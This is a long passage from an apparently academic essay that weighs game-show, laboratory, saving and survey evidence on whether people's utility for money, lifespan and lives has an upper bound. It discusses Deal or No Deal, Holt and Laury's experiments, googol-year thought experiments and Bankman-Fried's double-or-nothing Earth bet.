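### How the required prize changes with the stakes

The table gives the smallest prize that would persuade each agent to give up a sure amount for a 50% chance at the prize. The last two agents have $50,000 and trust the offer.

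| Explanation | Against a sure $100 | Against a sure $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, λ = 2, sure amount as reference point | $300 | $3 million |
| Weight of 0.4 on an even chance | $250 | $2.5 million |
| Weighting function p² | $400 | $4 million |
| Prospect theory, 1992 estimates, sure amount as reference point | about $375 | about $3.75 million |
| Imprecise coding | about $210 | about $2.1 million |
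| Distrust of the prize only, K = $1.5 million | $200.03 | none |
| Logarithmic utility of wealth | $200.20 | $22 million |
| Bounded utility of wealth, γ = 2 | $200.40 | none |

In the first five rows, the prize is the same multiple of the sure amount at any scale. Anyone who refused an even chance of $50 million in favour of a sure $1 million for one of these reasons would also refuse an even chance of $50 in favour of a sure dollar. I doubt many people would. If they accept the smaller gamble and refuse the larger one, their caution must grow with the stakes, which points to curvature in their utility function or to distrust.

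People appear to grow more cautious as the stakes rise, even over small sums. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, let students earn between €30 and €90 in a quiz and then waited four months so that the money would feel like their own. The students then chose between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Prospect theory predicts that people gamble when a loss is likely. With an 80% chance of losing €3, 91% of 34 students did gamble, but with an 80% chance of losing €90, only 37% did. Among 21 students who faced a 20% chance of loss, the share who gambled fell from 86% to 33%.

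A ceiling on the utility of wealth can't explain a change between €3 and €90, and these were losses in any case. So caution can grow with the stakes for reasons unrelated to such a ceiling.

### Observations that would separate a ceiling from its rivals

Each rival explanation predicts that refusals will change when an experimenter alters a particular factor. For an agent whose utility from total wealth is bounded, the same alteration should have no effect or a different kind of effect.

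- To test for loss aversion, an experimenter can describe the same final outcomes in two ways. One group chooses between a sure million and the flip. The other first receives the million and then decides whether to stake it. A ceiling predicts the same choices in both groups, and loss aversion predicts more refusals in the second.

- For narrow bracketing, the experimenter can restate each outcome as the person's total wealth, or add a consolation prize. With $10,000 for tails, the bracketer with logarithmic utility accepts at $100 million, but the γ = 2 agent with $50,000 still refuses every prize. Offering a package of flips is a poorer test, because some agents with a ceiling would accept ten flips together after refusing one.

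- Probability weighting usually shows up when both chances shrink in proportion. Under expected utility theory, with or without a ceiling, someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of X must also prefer a 2% chance of $1 million to a 1% chance of X. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the prize needed falls from about $2.7 million to about $1.5 million. The test misses a function like p², which keeps the ratio of the weights the same. Jane Doe's series of choices catches it, because an agent with linear utility and that function switches options as the starting chance rises.

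- Imprecise coding predicts that the people whose answers vary most from one occasion to the next will also be the most cautious, and Khaw and colleagues found this pattern in their first experiment. They also cite evidence that people become more risk-averse when they have to keep other things in mind. Refusals that disappear when people have time and a calculator are not evidence of a ceiling. Refusals that appear only in bids, and vanish in straight choices, are doubtful for the same reason.

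- Distrust should fade if people know why the offer is so generous and can see that the money is there. Participants were ten times more interested in a cheap plane ticket when they knew why it was cheap, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Do people see overly good deals as too good to be true*. Distrust can also make someone accept a flip for $5 million and refuse the same flip for $500 million. No utility function that rises with money allows that, whether it has a ceiling or not.

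## Choices over large sums of money

Television game shows provide some of the best evidence on how people choose when hundreds of thousands of dollars are at stake. Contestants have little reason to doubt that they will get their money, because the producers pay in front of millions of viewers. Economists have also run laboratory experiments with stakes as high as their budgets allow, and have estimated γ from the way households save.

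CRRA utility is bounded above when γ exceeds 1 and grows without limit otherwise, so an estimate of γ is most informative about whether utility has a ceiling when it is clearly above or below 1.

Whether γ is above or below 1 also affects how a permanent pay rise changes the hours people want to work, if they live on their wages and their enjoyment of spending doesn't depend on how long they work. If γ is below 1, they want to work longer, because each hour now buys more. If it is above 1, they want to work less, because they need the extra money less. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. The way working hours respond to pay is therefore evidence about γ.

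### Deal or No Deal

A contestant on *Deal or No Deal* picks one of 26 closed briefcases, each containing a different sum of money. In each round the contestant opens some of the other cases, revealing sums that are not in their own. A "banker" then offers a guaranteed amount for the contestant's case. The contestant either accepts and leaves, or plays on.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) examined every decision by 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States between 2002 and 2007. Prizes in the Dutch edition ran from one cent to €5 million. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Netherlands, €100,000 in the United States and €25,000 in Germany.

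A sure $1 million is 4% of the average payoff of a coin flip for $50 million. The Dutch banker's first offers averaged 6% of the average remaining prize, and all 51 contestants turned them down. But they could expect better offers later, so they were not choosing between a sure sum and an all-or-nothing gamble. Ten of them accepted offers in the third round. Those offers averaged 36% of the average remaining prize, which was about €410,000 for these ten. Many others refused offers of at least 70% of the average remaining prize when that average was above €100,000. Post and colleagues call this moderate risk aversion.

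They fitted a utility function to the choices in each country, assuming that contestants compare the current offer with the offers they might get in the next round. The function was

u(x) = [1 − exp(−α(W + x)^(1−β))]/α,

where x is the prize and W is the wealth that contestants seem to take into account, which they estimated from the choices. If α is close to zero, this is nearly a CRRA function with γ = β. If β is zero, it is a CARA function. The table shows what a coin flip between nothing and each prize is worth under the fitted functions. The last row, which follows from the fitted values of α, β and W, gives the most that a flip for any prize could be worth.

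| Prize on heads | Netherlands | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €497 | €498 | €499 |
| €10,000 | €4,730 | €4,800 | €4,920 |
| €100,000 | about €32,000 | €32,000 | about €43,000 |
| €1 million | €70,500 | €44,000 | €151,000 |
| Any prize | about €75,000 | about €44,000 | about €157,000 |

All three functions have a low ceiling. A Dutch contestant with the fitted function would prefer a sure €1 million to a 95% chance of any amount, however large. But the formula has a ceiling whenever α is positive and β is below 1, so the fit does not test whether utility has a ceiling. The German figure for €1 million is also extrapolated far beyond the largest German prize of €250,000.

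The fitted curves' errors are also evidence against a ceiling on utility at these sums. If utility levelled off below €1 million, the luckiest contestants should be the most willing to accept the banker's offer, because they have the most to lose and little left to gain. Post and colleagues sorted contestants by their luck so far and found that Dutch contestants accepted the offer in 25% of decisions if they had been lucky, 14% if they had been unlucky, and 31% if neither. The other two countries had the same pattern.

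A German contestant named Susanne, with only the €100,000 and €150,000 prizes remaining, refused an offer of exactly €125,000 and won the larger sum. Frank, a Dutch contestant who had just lost his last chance of a large prize, turned down €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000 and won €10. Post and colleagues suggest that contestants measure their prizes against what they expected earlier in the game. Someone who had hoped for €500,000 may see €6,000 as a loss and gamble to avoid it.

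An experiment in a Rotterdam lecture hall tested this. Forty students played with the Dutch prizes divided by 10,000, so that the average prize was about €40 and the largest was €500. Another 40 played for ten times as much. Both groups stopped in round 6.9 on average, and the highest offers they refused averaged 82.4% of the average remaining prize in the smaller game and 82.5% in the larger. If the students in the smaller game are treated as expected utility maximisers, the utility function fitted to their choices values a coin flip for €1,000 at €36, while the function fitted to the Dutch contestants' choices values it at €497. The curve fitted to the larger game is stretched by about a factor of ten relative to the curve for the smaller game.

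Multiplying the prizes by ten should not change a ceiling on the utility of wealth. These results suggest that much of the apparent levelling off of utility in one game is a response to that game's range of prizes.

### Other estimates from the same show

Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) studied the Italian edition, with prizes above half a million dollars. Using a model in which contestants plan ahead, they estimated a γ of about 1 for the average player. Contestants were almost risk-neutral over small sums and risk-averse over large ones, as Rabin's theorem requires if expected utility theory is to explain both. But other theories fitted the high-stakes choices equally well, so the estimate measures how cautious contestants were and leaves open whether the declining value of money was the cause.

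The Italian banker knows what is in each case and may give hints through the offers, but according to Post and colleagues, allowing for this did not change Bombardini and Trebbi's conclusions. A rival study that Post's team reviews, by Fabrizio Botti and others, used the same show and found that CARA fitted better than CRRA. CARA utility always has a ceiling, while CRRA utility with a γ of 1 has none, so the two studies have opposite implications for whether utility is bounded. Unlike Bombardini and Trebbi, Botti's team also assumed that contestants ignored later offers and compared the current one with the remaining prizes.

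The estimates also depend on how much wealth contestants are assumed to have. An early working paper, also titled *Deal or No Deal?*, used 53 episodes from Australia and the Netherlands. Its average estimate of γ was between roughly 1 and 2, depending on whether initial wealth was set at zero or as much as 50,000. Contestants' risk aversion varied widely, and some sought risk.

### Hoosier Millionaire

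The Indiana state lottery's weekly show, *Hoosier Millionaire*, offered a choice much closer to the one between a sure million and a coin flip. From February 1994, the winner of each show's opening games could take $100,000 and leave, or give it up and draw one of four equally likely prizes: $150,000, $200,000, $1 million, or a bundle of scratch cards that had cost $1,000. A winner who drew $150,000 or $200,000 could keep it or give it up and draw again.

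Of 188 contestants who faced this choice, 129 gambled. They had typically won about $20,000 earlier in the show. A CRRA agent who counted only those winnings as wealth would gamble if γ was below about 1.35. However, the lottery paid the million in 25 yearly instalments. If the agent discounted those payments at 10% a year, the threshold would fall to about 1.2.

Under earlier rules everyone had to make the first draw. Those who drew $150,000 or $200,000 then decided whether to risk it by drawing again, and only 5 of 45 did. An agent with logarithmic utility who holds $150,000 and another $21,000 in winnings is almost exactly indifferent between keeping the money and drawing again, if the agent ignores the instalments. So most of these contestants behaved as if their γ was about 1 or more when they held $150,000.

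If the two groups had similar attitudes to risk, most contestants had a γ between about 1 and 1.35, or between 0.7 and 1.2 if they discounted the instalments at 10%. Published estimates of the average run from about 0.6 to 1.4, depending on assumptions about how contestants treat the instalments, how far they plan ahead and how much wealth they take into account. Whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on these assumptions, even with simple odds and real prizes of up to $1 million.

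All of these contestants chose to seek a place on a show. *Hoosier Millionaire* drew its entrants from people who bought scratch cards. The Dutch *Deal or No Deal* invited players of a national lottery, and its last two candidates could leave before the main game with a prize worth at least €20,000. More cautious candidates may have taken that prize. The American producers picked contestants partly for their looks and personalities. The average γ could therefore be higher in the general population than among contestants. Bright lights and an excited audience may also make people bolder than they would be at home, although contestants could discuss each offer with a friend or relative.

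### Raising the stakes in the laboratory

Laboratory prizes are much smaller, but an experimenter can give the same person the same choice at several scales. Holt and Laury did this with 212 people, most of them students, in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Each person made ten choices between a safe gamble, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. In both gambles, the chance of the higher payment was 10% in the first choice and rose by ten percentage points each time. A risk-neutral person picks the safe gamble four times and then switches to the risky one.

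Participants then made the same choices with all the payments multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Most people answered first with hypothetical money and then with real money. Holt and Laury paid them for one randomly selected choice from each real-money set.

| Scale | Highest prize | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, hypothetical money |
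|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.85 | 5.2 | not asked |
| 20 | $77 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 | $192.50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 | $346.50 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

People became much more cautious as real stakes rose. At the largest scale, 6 of 18 people avoided the risky gamble until it was certain to pay $346.50. A CRRA agent makes the same number of safe choices at every scale, so a single γ cannot describe these results. Holt and Laury instead fitted the type of utility function that Post and colleagues later used. Its relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to 1 at about $127 and about 1.8 at $346.50.

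This function has a ceiling and fits the data well over the range that Holt and Laury tested. But it implies that people prefer a certain $77 to a coin flip for any sum, however large, which matches one of Cox and Sadiraj's examples of implausible caution. Post and colleagues report that *Deal or No Deal* contestants with this function would usually have accepted the banker's first offer, but nobody in their sample did. A ceiling inferred from prizes of a few hundred dollars therefore does not reliably predict choices over a few hundred thousand.

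### Real and hypothetical money

The hypothetical choices in Holt and Laury's experiment hardly changed with the stakes. Of the 93 people who made both hypothetical and real choices at 20 times the original payments, 44 made more safe choices with real money, 42 made the same number, and 7 made fewer. Holt and Laury conclude that people underestimate how strongly they will avoid large risks.

Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, warned that people might grow more cautious simply because the high-stakes choices came later. Holt and Laury replied under the same title with new data without order effects. Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010), in *Rationality on the rise*, cite both of Holt and Laury's papers as evidence that people grow more cautious as real stakes rise, but not as hypothetical ones do.

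Real and imagined losses show a similar contrast. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's students gambled much less often as the real losses grew. They compare this result with an experiment by Nathalie Etchart-Vincent on imagined losses. When a loss was likely, her participants gambled in 65% of choices at about $1,190 and still in 56% at about $13,310. The sums and probabilities differed between the two experiments, which may explain part of the contrast.

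For polls about $50,000 or $50 million, this suggests that even more people would take the sure money if the offer were real. The bias would then strengthen the claim that people refuse such gambles. But it would also make polls a poor way to measure how refusals change as the prize grows, which a test for a ceiling on utility requires.

### What makes people more cautious as stakes rise

The economist Harry Markowitz suggested in 1952 that most people would prefer a 10% chance of $10 to a sure dollar, but would take a sure $1 million over a 10% chance of $10 million. Later experiments broadly support him, at least for gains. Economists still disagree about whether this shift comes from how people value money or how they weigh probabilities.

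Fehr-Duda and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran an experiment with 153 students in Beijing in 2005. Each student compared 56 gambles with lists of sure amounts, which showed how much each gamble was worth to them. Half the gambles were framed as gains and half as losses. The largest prize was 950 yuan, and the students had about 700 yuan a month to spend. Each student received real payment for one small-stakes choice and one large-stakes choice.

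Fehr-Duda and colleagues found that students became more cautious over gains as the stakes rose, but showed no clear trend over losses. When they estimated the curvature of utility and the weighting of probabilities separately, the curvature did not change with the stakes. Instead, about 73% of the students gave less weight to their chances of winning when the prizes were large. The rest came close to maximising their average payoff at both low and high stakes. On this account, growing caution is not evidence that utility levels off, let alone that it is bounded.

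Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017), in *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, argue that such results depend partly on the formula for utility. Fehr-Duda and colleagues used a power function, which cannot by itself describe people who seek risk over small sums and avoid it over large ones. Bouchouicha and Vieider gave 45 students at the University of Reading choices with prizes from £10 to £200, and paid two people in the class for one choice each. The students sought risk when offered an even chance of £10, but were cautious when offered an even chance of £200. A second group of 41 answered hypothetical questions about sums from £200 to £100,000. They too became more cautious about gains as the prizes grew, so hypothetical answers can respond to stakes when the range is wide enough.

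Bouchouicha and Vieider compared several utility functions within prospect theory. A logarithmic function, ln(1 + kx)/k, fitted choices in both the real-money and hypothetical experiments better than a power function or the CARA exponential. With this function, the effect of stakes on probability weights disappeared in the real-money experiment but remained in the hypothetical one when they compared the two smallest prizes with the rest.

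The logarithmic function has no ceiling and the exponential function does, so this result favours unbounded utility over one kind of bounded utility. In the real-money experiment, the logarithmic function also did better than a more flexible function that can have a ceiling. But the fit depends on how quickly each curve bends between £10 and £100,000, and no finite set of choices can show what happens beyond the largest prize.

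The fitted values of k also suggest that people adjust to the range of prizes, as the Rotterdam students did. The utility function ln(1 + kx)/k ranks gambles the same way as logarithmic utility for someone with wealth of 1/k. This implied wealth is about £63 in the real-money experiment and about £82,000 in the hypothetical one. The students in the two experiments came from the same university, so their real wealth is unlikely to have differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

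The effect of actual wealth seems to depend on the size of the stakes. In *Ready to Take Risks?*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre i Benach compared pupils at an expensive private school in Barcelona with pupils at a public school in a poor district. With almost nothing at stake, the estimated chance of choosing the sure amount was 31% for the wealthier pupils and 74% for the poorer ones. The wealthier pupils' caution rose faster with the stakes, and above about €36 they were estimated to be the more cautious group. The utility functions economists usually favour imply that richer people are less cautious about any given sum. The results fit that prediction only for small amounts, although the reversal at larger ones was weak.

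### Estimates from saving

Households' saving decisions provide evidence about γ. When households buy shares, they give up some spending now for an uncertain amount later. Under the consumption Euler equation, a household saves until the utility it loses today equals the utility it expects to gain in future. Economists can then use how spending moves with investment returns to estimate how quickly marginal utility falls.

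Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of this kind from 92 studies. They included only studies that separate aversion to risk from reluctance to shift spending over time, which the simplest models treat as the same thing. They found that published estimates are too high on average because of publication bias, meaning that some results are more likely to be published than others. After they correct for this, the average γ is about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The values economists assume in their models are even larger than the estimates.

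Taken at face value, the figures from finance imply a very low ceiling on utility. If γ is 7, doubling someone's wealth provides over 98% of all the utility they could still gain, so they would choose a sure doubling over a 98% chance of any fortune, however large. The *Hoosier Millionaire* contestants who gave up $100,000 for a one-in-four chance of $1 million, and some chance of almost nothing, were far less cautious. The estimates from saving are based on changes in household spending that are small compared with a jump from $50,000 to $50 million. They are little evidence of how people value such a jump unless γ is the same at both scales, and the experiments with rising stakes give good reason to doubt that it is.

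### From large prizes to vastly larger ones

The average estimates of γ from Italy, Indiana and the economics literature on saving are all close to 1. Whether γ is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference over the sums that contestants play for, but an enormous difference over much larger sums. The table gives the value of a coin flip to three CRRA agents who each have $50,000. The largest prize is Levy's figure for all the wealth in the world.

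| γ | Flip for $500,000 | Flip for $5 million | Flip for $1,000 trillion | Highest value for any prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $128,000 | $604,000 | $2.4 trillion | no limit |
| 1 | $116,000 | $452,000 | $7.1 billion | no limit |
| 1.1 | $104,000 | $336,000 | $21 million | $51 million |

At $500,000, the agent with γ = 0.9 values the flip 23% more than the agent with γ = 1.1 does. At $1,000 trillion, it values the flip more than 100,000 times as much. The estimates of γ from *Hoosier Millionaire* alone vary by more than 0.2, so choices over game-show prizes are not enough to determine which row describes people better.

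The rise in caution with stakes is also consistent with both bounded and unbounded utility. In Holt and Laury's fitted function, relative risk aversion passes 1 and keeps climbing, so utility is bounded. In Bouchouicha and Vieider's, it equals kx/(1 + kx), which climbs towards 1 but never reaches it, so utility grows without limit. The largest prize in any of these studies was €5 million, and the resources of other stars and galaxies would be worth vastly more. Applying these estimates to a gamble on that scale requires an assumption about relative risk aversion at levels of wealth that no one has ever had.

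## Choices over lives, very long lifespans and the human future

Money prizes are limited by how much money exists, so even an agent with unbounded utility may refuse every long shot that anyone could pay out. A thought experiment can offer extra life without such a limit. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon describes one that she attributes to Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. People choose between a happy life in the United States for certain and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. "Apparently most people" choose the ordinary life, she says, though she would not.

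Salamon was speaking about AI safety at a 2011 conference and gave no sample size, percentages or survey, so the claim is best treated as a report of informal questioning. Posner (2004), in *Catastrophe*, calls the conversion of humans into nearly immortal "near-gods" a dubious benefit, and one smaller than the loss from extinction. He adds that the change might count as a form of extinction, because people think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us. This is one scholar's argument and is not evidence of how many people agree. But it suggests a reason to refuse that has little to do with risk, namely that the person may not believe that the being who enjoys the googol years would be them.

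### What refusing a googol years implies

Suppose a person does regard the long life as their own, each year of it is as good as an ordinary year, and losing the gamble means immediate death. The table gives the smallest chance of the long life that each of four agents would accept in place of 60 more ordinary years. The last agent discounts the future, so each year counts 1% less than the year before.

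| Utility of t more years | Bounded above? | 1,000 years | 1 million years | A googol years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | No | 6% | 0.006% | practically 0% |
| ln(1 + t) | No | 60% | 30% | 1.8% |
| ln(1 + ln(1 + t)) | No | 79% | 61% | 30% |
| Discounted at 1% a year | Yes | 45% | 45% | 45% |

A googol is so large that even the agent with logarithmic utility takes the 10% chance. Someone who refuses it therefore has a utility function that flattens faster than this logarithm, which is more than we can infer from most choices over money. But the agent in the third row also refuses, and its utility has no upper limit. Salamon suggests that anyone tempted by the 10% chance should imagine a chance of one in 10²⁰ instead, and will probably prove quite risk-averse. That is likely true, but the logarithmic agent would also refuse those odds, so refusing them is weaker evidence of a ceiling than refusing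 the 10% chance.

The choice also depends on how much better a superhuman year is than an ordinary one. If it is worth more than about 4.5 ordinary years, the agent that discounts at 1% accepts the 10% chance despite the ceiling on its utility.

The economist Bryan Caplan posed a simpler version on Econlib (2008). With probability p you live forever at your current age, and otherwise you die at once, without pain. Caplan reasoned that, since happiness stays fairly flat over time, expected utility theory seems to recommend accepting a tiny p. But he found it hard to say that he would accept a p below one in three, and he would be unenthusiastic about a p of one half. His main reason was that the people he cared about would suffer more from his death than they would gain from his immortality, though he thought he would hesitate even if he were fully selfish.

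His readers disagreed widely. One would accept a very small p, another about 10%, and a 45-year-old wanted 40%. A reader in his early twenties would struggle to accept more than a 5% chance of death. One 25-year-old wanted at least even odds for eternal youth and 10% for the immortality of a vampire, who can still be killed, but would refuse indestructibility at any odds. He considered a longer guaranteed life worse because he wasn't sure he could bear being unable to die. These are only a couple of dozen blog comments, but they show how much the answer depends on what people imagine the prize to be.

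Another reader pointed out that anyone who discounts the future needs a high p. With a discount rate r and T years left to live, the required chance of an endless life is 1 − e^(−rT). At 1% a year and 40 years, this is 33%, which is Caplan's figure. The reader also noted that uncertainty about the future is enough to produce a discount rate. If the arrangement has a 1% risk of failing each year, the prize lasts about 100 years on average. Someone with 40 years left and utility linear in years would then refuse a 33% chance, even with no ceiling on utility.

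### Gambling with other people's lives

Researchers have better data on choices about other people's survival. In *Is human life worth peanuts?*, Shimizu and Udagawa adapted a problem by Kahneman and Tversky for a 2011 online experiment with 1,049 people in Japan. In the problem, a group of patients faces death. One plan cures a third of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of curing them all. Each participant read about one group and rated the two plans on a six-point scale. Some participants read how many people each plan would save, and others read how many would die.

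| Patients | Preferred the gamble, "saved" wording | Preferred the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| 600 strangers | 28% | 41% |
| Six strangers | 37% | 52% |
| Six friends | 39% | 55% |
| A family of six | 42% | 60% |

People were more cautious with 600 lives than with six, much as they grow more cautious with larger sums of money. But they gambled more for a family than for strangers, which is the opposite of what they did with goods. In companion experiments, people were more willing to gamble for cheap drinks and household goods than for expensive ones. (The difference between friends and strangers was too small to be statistically significant.)

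One explanation is that under the cautious plan, four members of the family are certain to die. If losing four is almost as bad as losing all six, each additional survivor adds more utility than the one before, and the utility curve bends upwards. A person could feel this way about a family and still have a ceiling on the value of much larger numbers of lives, so the result is mainly evidence against assuming that the curve has the same shape for every kind of stake.

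Shimizu and Udagawa also collect earlier results, mostly from American and European students. In one study by X. T. Wang and a colleague that used the "saved" wording, 64% gambled when six lives were at stake, 68% for 60, 40% for 600 and 41% for 6,000. In another, 70% gambled for six people and 36% for 6 billion, roughly everyone alive in 2000. So caution rose sharply somewhere between 60 and 600 lives, then hardly changed between 600 and 6 billion.

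If utility levelled off well below 2 billion lives, saving 2 billion for certain would be nearly as good as saving all 6 billion, and almost everyone should refuse a gamble that probably saves nobody. More than a third of respondents took the gamble, but only 50 people answered that version. When the question described deaths instead of survivors, 66% of another 50 took it. The outcomes were identical in both versions, so a fixed utility function over the number of survivors cannot explain the difference, whether or not it is bounded.

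### Choosing a prize at equal odds

Most of the difficulties in interpreting refusals come from the odds. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, avoided them by using hypothetical lotteries that all had the same chance of winning. They asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life", and participants answered by picking one of the lotteries. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last.

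Between 8% and 39% of people in each country chose the top prize of $100 billion, which would have made them the richest person in the world at the time. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. An article by Bain on ZME Science reports that in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Almost 40% of Indonesians wanted the $100 billion, compared with fewer than 20% of Britons. Younger people were more likely to want it, but gender, education and socioeconomic status made little difference.

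If the chance of winning is p in every lottery, a person who picks $10 million over $100 billion reveals that

p·u($10 million) ≥ p·u($100 billion),

and p cancels. How the person weighs probabilities doesn't matter, nor does any reluctance to give up a sure thing, because there is no sure thing. Taken at face value, the choice shows that the extra $99.99 billion adds nothing. Economists call this satiation. It is a much stronger property than bounded utility. The CRRA agent with γ = 2 and the CARA agent from earlier sections both have a ceiling, but they never quite reach it, so they would pick the $100 billion every time. So would an agent with logarithmic utility. The minority who chose the top prize may therefore have bounded utility too.

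For someone who is satiated at $10 million, a coin flip for $50 million is no better than a coin flip for $10 million. An agent with $50,000 and logarithmic utility up to $10 million would prefer a sure $1 million to either flip.

A winner could keep $10 million of the $100 billion and give away the rest, so it is hard to see how the larger prize could be worse unless great wealth brings trouble. People probably took the question literally and named the sum their own ideal life would require. If so, the study is good evidence that many people can imagine having enough for themselves, but poor evidence that they see no value in more money for other purposes. Those who chose the top prize were more likely to say they would use it to help others, although they did not rank helping others any higher among their values.

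Some participants may also have misjudged what the sums would buy. Quartz notes that $1 million gives a 38-year-old only about $25,000 a year, which is a modest income for an absolutely ideal life.

### Gambles on extinction

Opinions about extinction are easier to find than evidence of how much extinction risk people would accept for a far better future. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled thought AI would probably make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These figures show how likely voters think extinction is and how they rank AI among political issues, but not what odds of extinction they would accept for a better future.

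Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, studied the trade-off with small amounts of real money. Their 157 participants made 100 choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery paid a penny half the time. The risky one paid ten pence 47.5% of the time, but had a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. On extinction, some players kept their earlier winnings and others lost everything.

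For a player who keeps past winnings, the risky lottery pays 4.25 pence more on average than the safe one but carries a 5% chance of losing all future earnings. A risk-neutral player should therefore play safe as long as future earnings are worth more than 85 pence, choosing the safe lottery 56 times and then the risky one 44 times. Such a player goes extinct about nine times in ten, but late enough that the lost earnings are small.

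Participants roughly followed this logic. Halfway through, they chose the risky lottery an estimated 47% of the time if they could keep their winnings and 10% of the time if they could lose them. Maier and colleagues found risk aversion in the first group, but the second group stayed close to the strategy that maximises average earnings. Refusing to risk extinction is therefore not necessarily a sign of risk aversion, let alone bounded utility. People may refuse simply because they have so much to lose. However, the sums were trivial, and the effects of extinction ended with the experiment.

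### Bankman-Fried's bet on the world

Sam Bankman-Fried gave the best-known answer in favour of gambling. In January 2022 he headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Cowen (2022) asked him whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who wants the greatest total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He said yes, adding that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

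Bankman-Fried accepted the offer with caveats. He said the two Earths would have to be in universes that never interact, since otherwise people from the first might have colonised the second anyway, and duplicating Earth would not double the total value. He also wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

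His answer follows from risk neutrality. Each round raises the average number of Earths by 2%. After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise there are none, so the average is about 1.22. After 100 rounds the average is 7.2, but the chance that anything survives is about 6 in 10³⁰. A risk-neutral player always prefers one more round, and a player who never stops ends up with nothing with probability one.

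An agent will decline the first round if it values two Earths at less than 1.96 times as much as one. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number of Earths would decline, even though its utility has no upper limit, so the fact that many people find the bet appalling is almost no evidence that their utility is bounded. Accepting the bet at every scale is far more informative, because it requires each doubling to multiply utility by at least 1.96, and utility that keeps growing this way eventually passes any finite limit. If Bankman-Fried meant what he said, his utility for the welfare of the world was unbounded and very nearly linear.

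Bankman-Fried was less sure about infinity. He told Cowen that the mathematics works well as long as the numbers are finite, and that nobody had a good account of infinite happiness, but he thought the problem mattered.

Bankman-Fried defended similar reasoning in a podcast in April 2022, starting from the goal of having as much impact on the world as possible. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* sums up his position as the belief that altruists should flip coins. In 2024, after the collapse of FTX and Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin on whether life on earth would continue. Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) set the judge's remark beside the passage from Cowen's conversation with him. Bankman-Fried's answer to a hypothetical question counts against the claim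 that every human being's utility has a ceiling, though it can't show what most people want.

### A full life, other people's safety, and very large numbers

A person may turn down a googol years because they think one life can contain only so much. Posner's doubts about near-gods suggest this view, as do the blog readers who regard immortality as a curse. But value can be limited within each life and still grow without limit as the number of lives increases. Suppose that no life, however long, is worth more than five ordinary ones, and that the values of different people's lives add up. A 10% chance of a googol years is then worth at most half an ordinary life, so the person would not give up an ordinary life for it. A 10% chance of creating 100 more ordinary lives is worth ten, so the person would give up one for it. Bankman-Fried's answers had something of this pattern. He agreed with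 Cowen that adding new people is cheaper than extending existing lives, and did not find research on life extension very compelling, but he would bet the Earth for a second one.

Reluctance to put other people at risk is a separate matter. Cowen's game risks the lives of billions of people who have not agreed to play, and many would think it wrong to accept even if they would happily take the same odds with only their own lives at stake. Caplan's concern for his family is a milder case. An experimenter could test for this reluctance by changing who bears the loss, or by stipulating that everyone affected has consented. The problem with the patients already comes close to such a test. If doctors choose at random whom to cure, every patient has a one-third chance of survival under either plan, so the gamble makes nobody's prospects worse. Most people who read the "saved" wording still preferred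 the certain plan, and they seem to have wanted to make sure that somebody would live.

Finally, people may not grasp how large the numbers are. Maier and colleagues review research on scope insensitivity, the tendency not to value things in proportion to their quantity. In decisions about extinction, they expect it to make people too willing to gamble, because losing a very long future feels little worse than losing a short one. In Posner's choice it would make people too cautious, since a googol years may sound much like a thousand. The near-identical answers about 600, 6,000 and 6 billion lives could have the same cause.

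Insensitivity to numbers and a ceiling on utility are easy to confuse, because either would lead a person to demand the same chance of winning whether the prize is a million years of life or a googol. A second question can help to distinguish them. An experimenter could ask someone guaranteed a million years what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance to live a googol years instead. Someone whose utility is already close to its ceiling at a million years should accept almost no risk. Someone who would accept a 20% risk must value the googol years at least 1.25 times as much, and under expected utility theory should have demanded a correspondingly smaller chance of winning them in the first question. If the two answers conflict, the first is poor evidence of a ceiling.

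## Whether refusals would survive reflection

People who refuse a gamble for a googol years of life because they can't grasp the number might change their minds after thinking about it. A refusal helps predict how someone would choose on reflection only if it would survive that reflection. Refusals based on arithmetic mistakes presumably would not. It is harder to judge whether refusals based on a ceiling on utility would survive, because philosophers disagree about whether careful thought undermines or supports such a ceiling.

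### Ten thousand good trades

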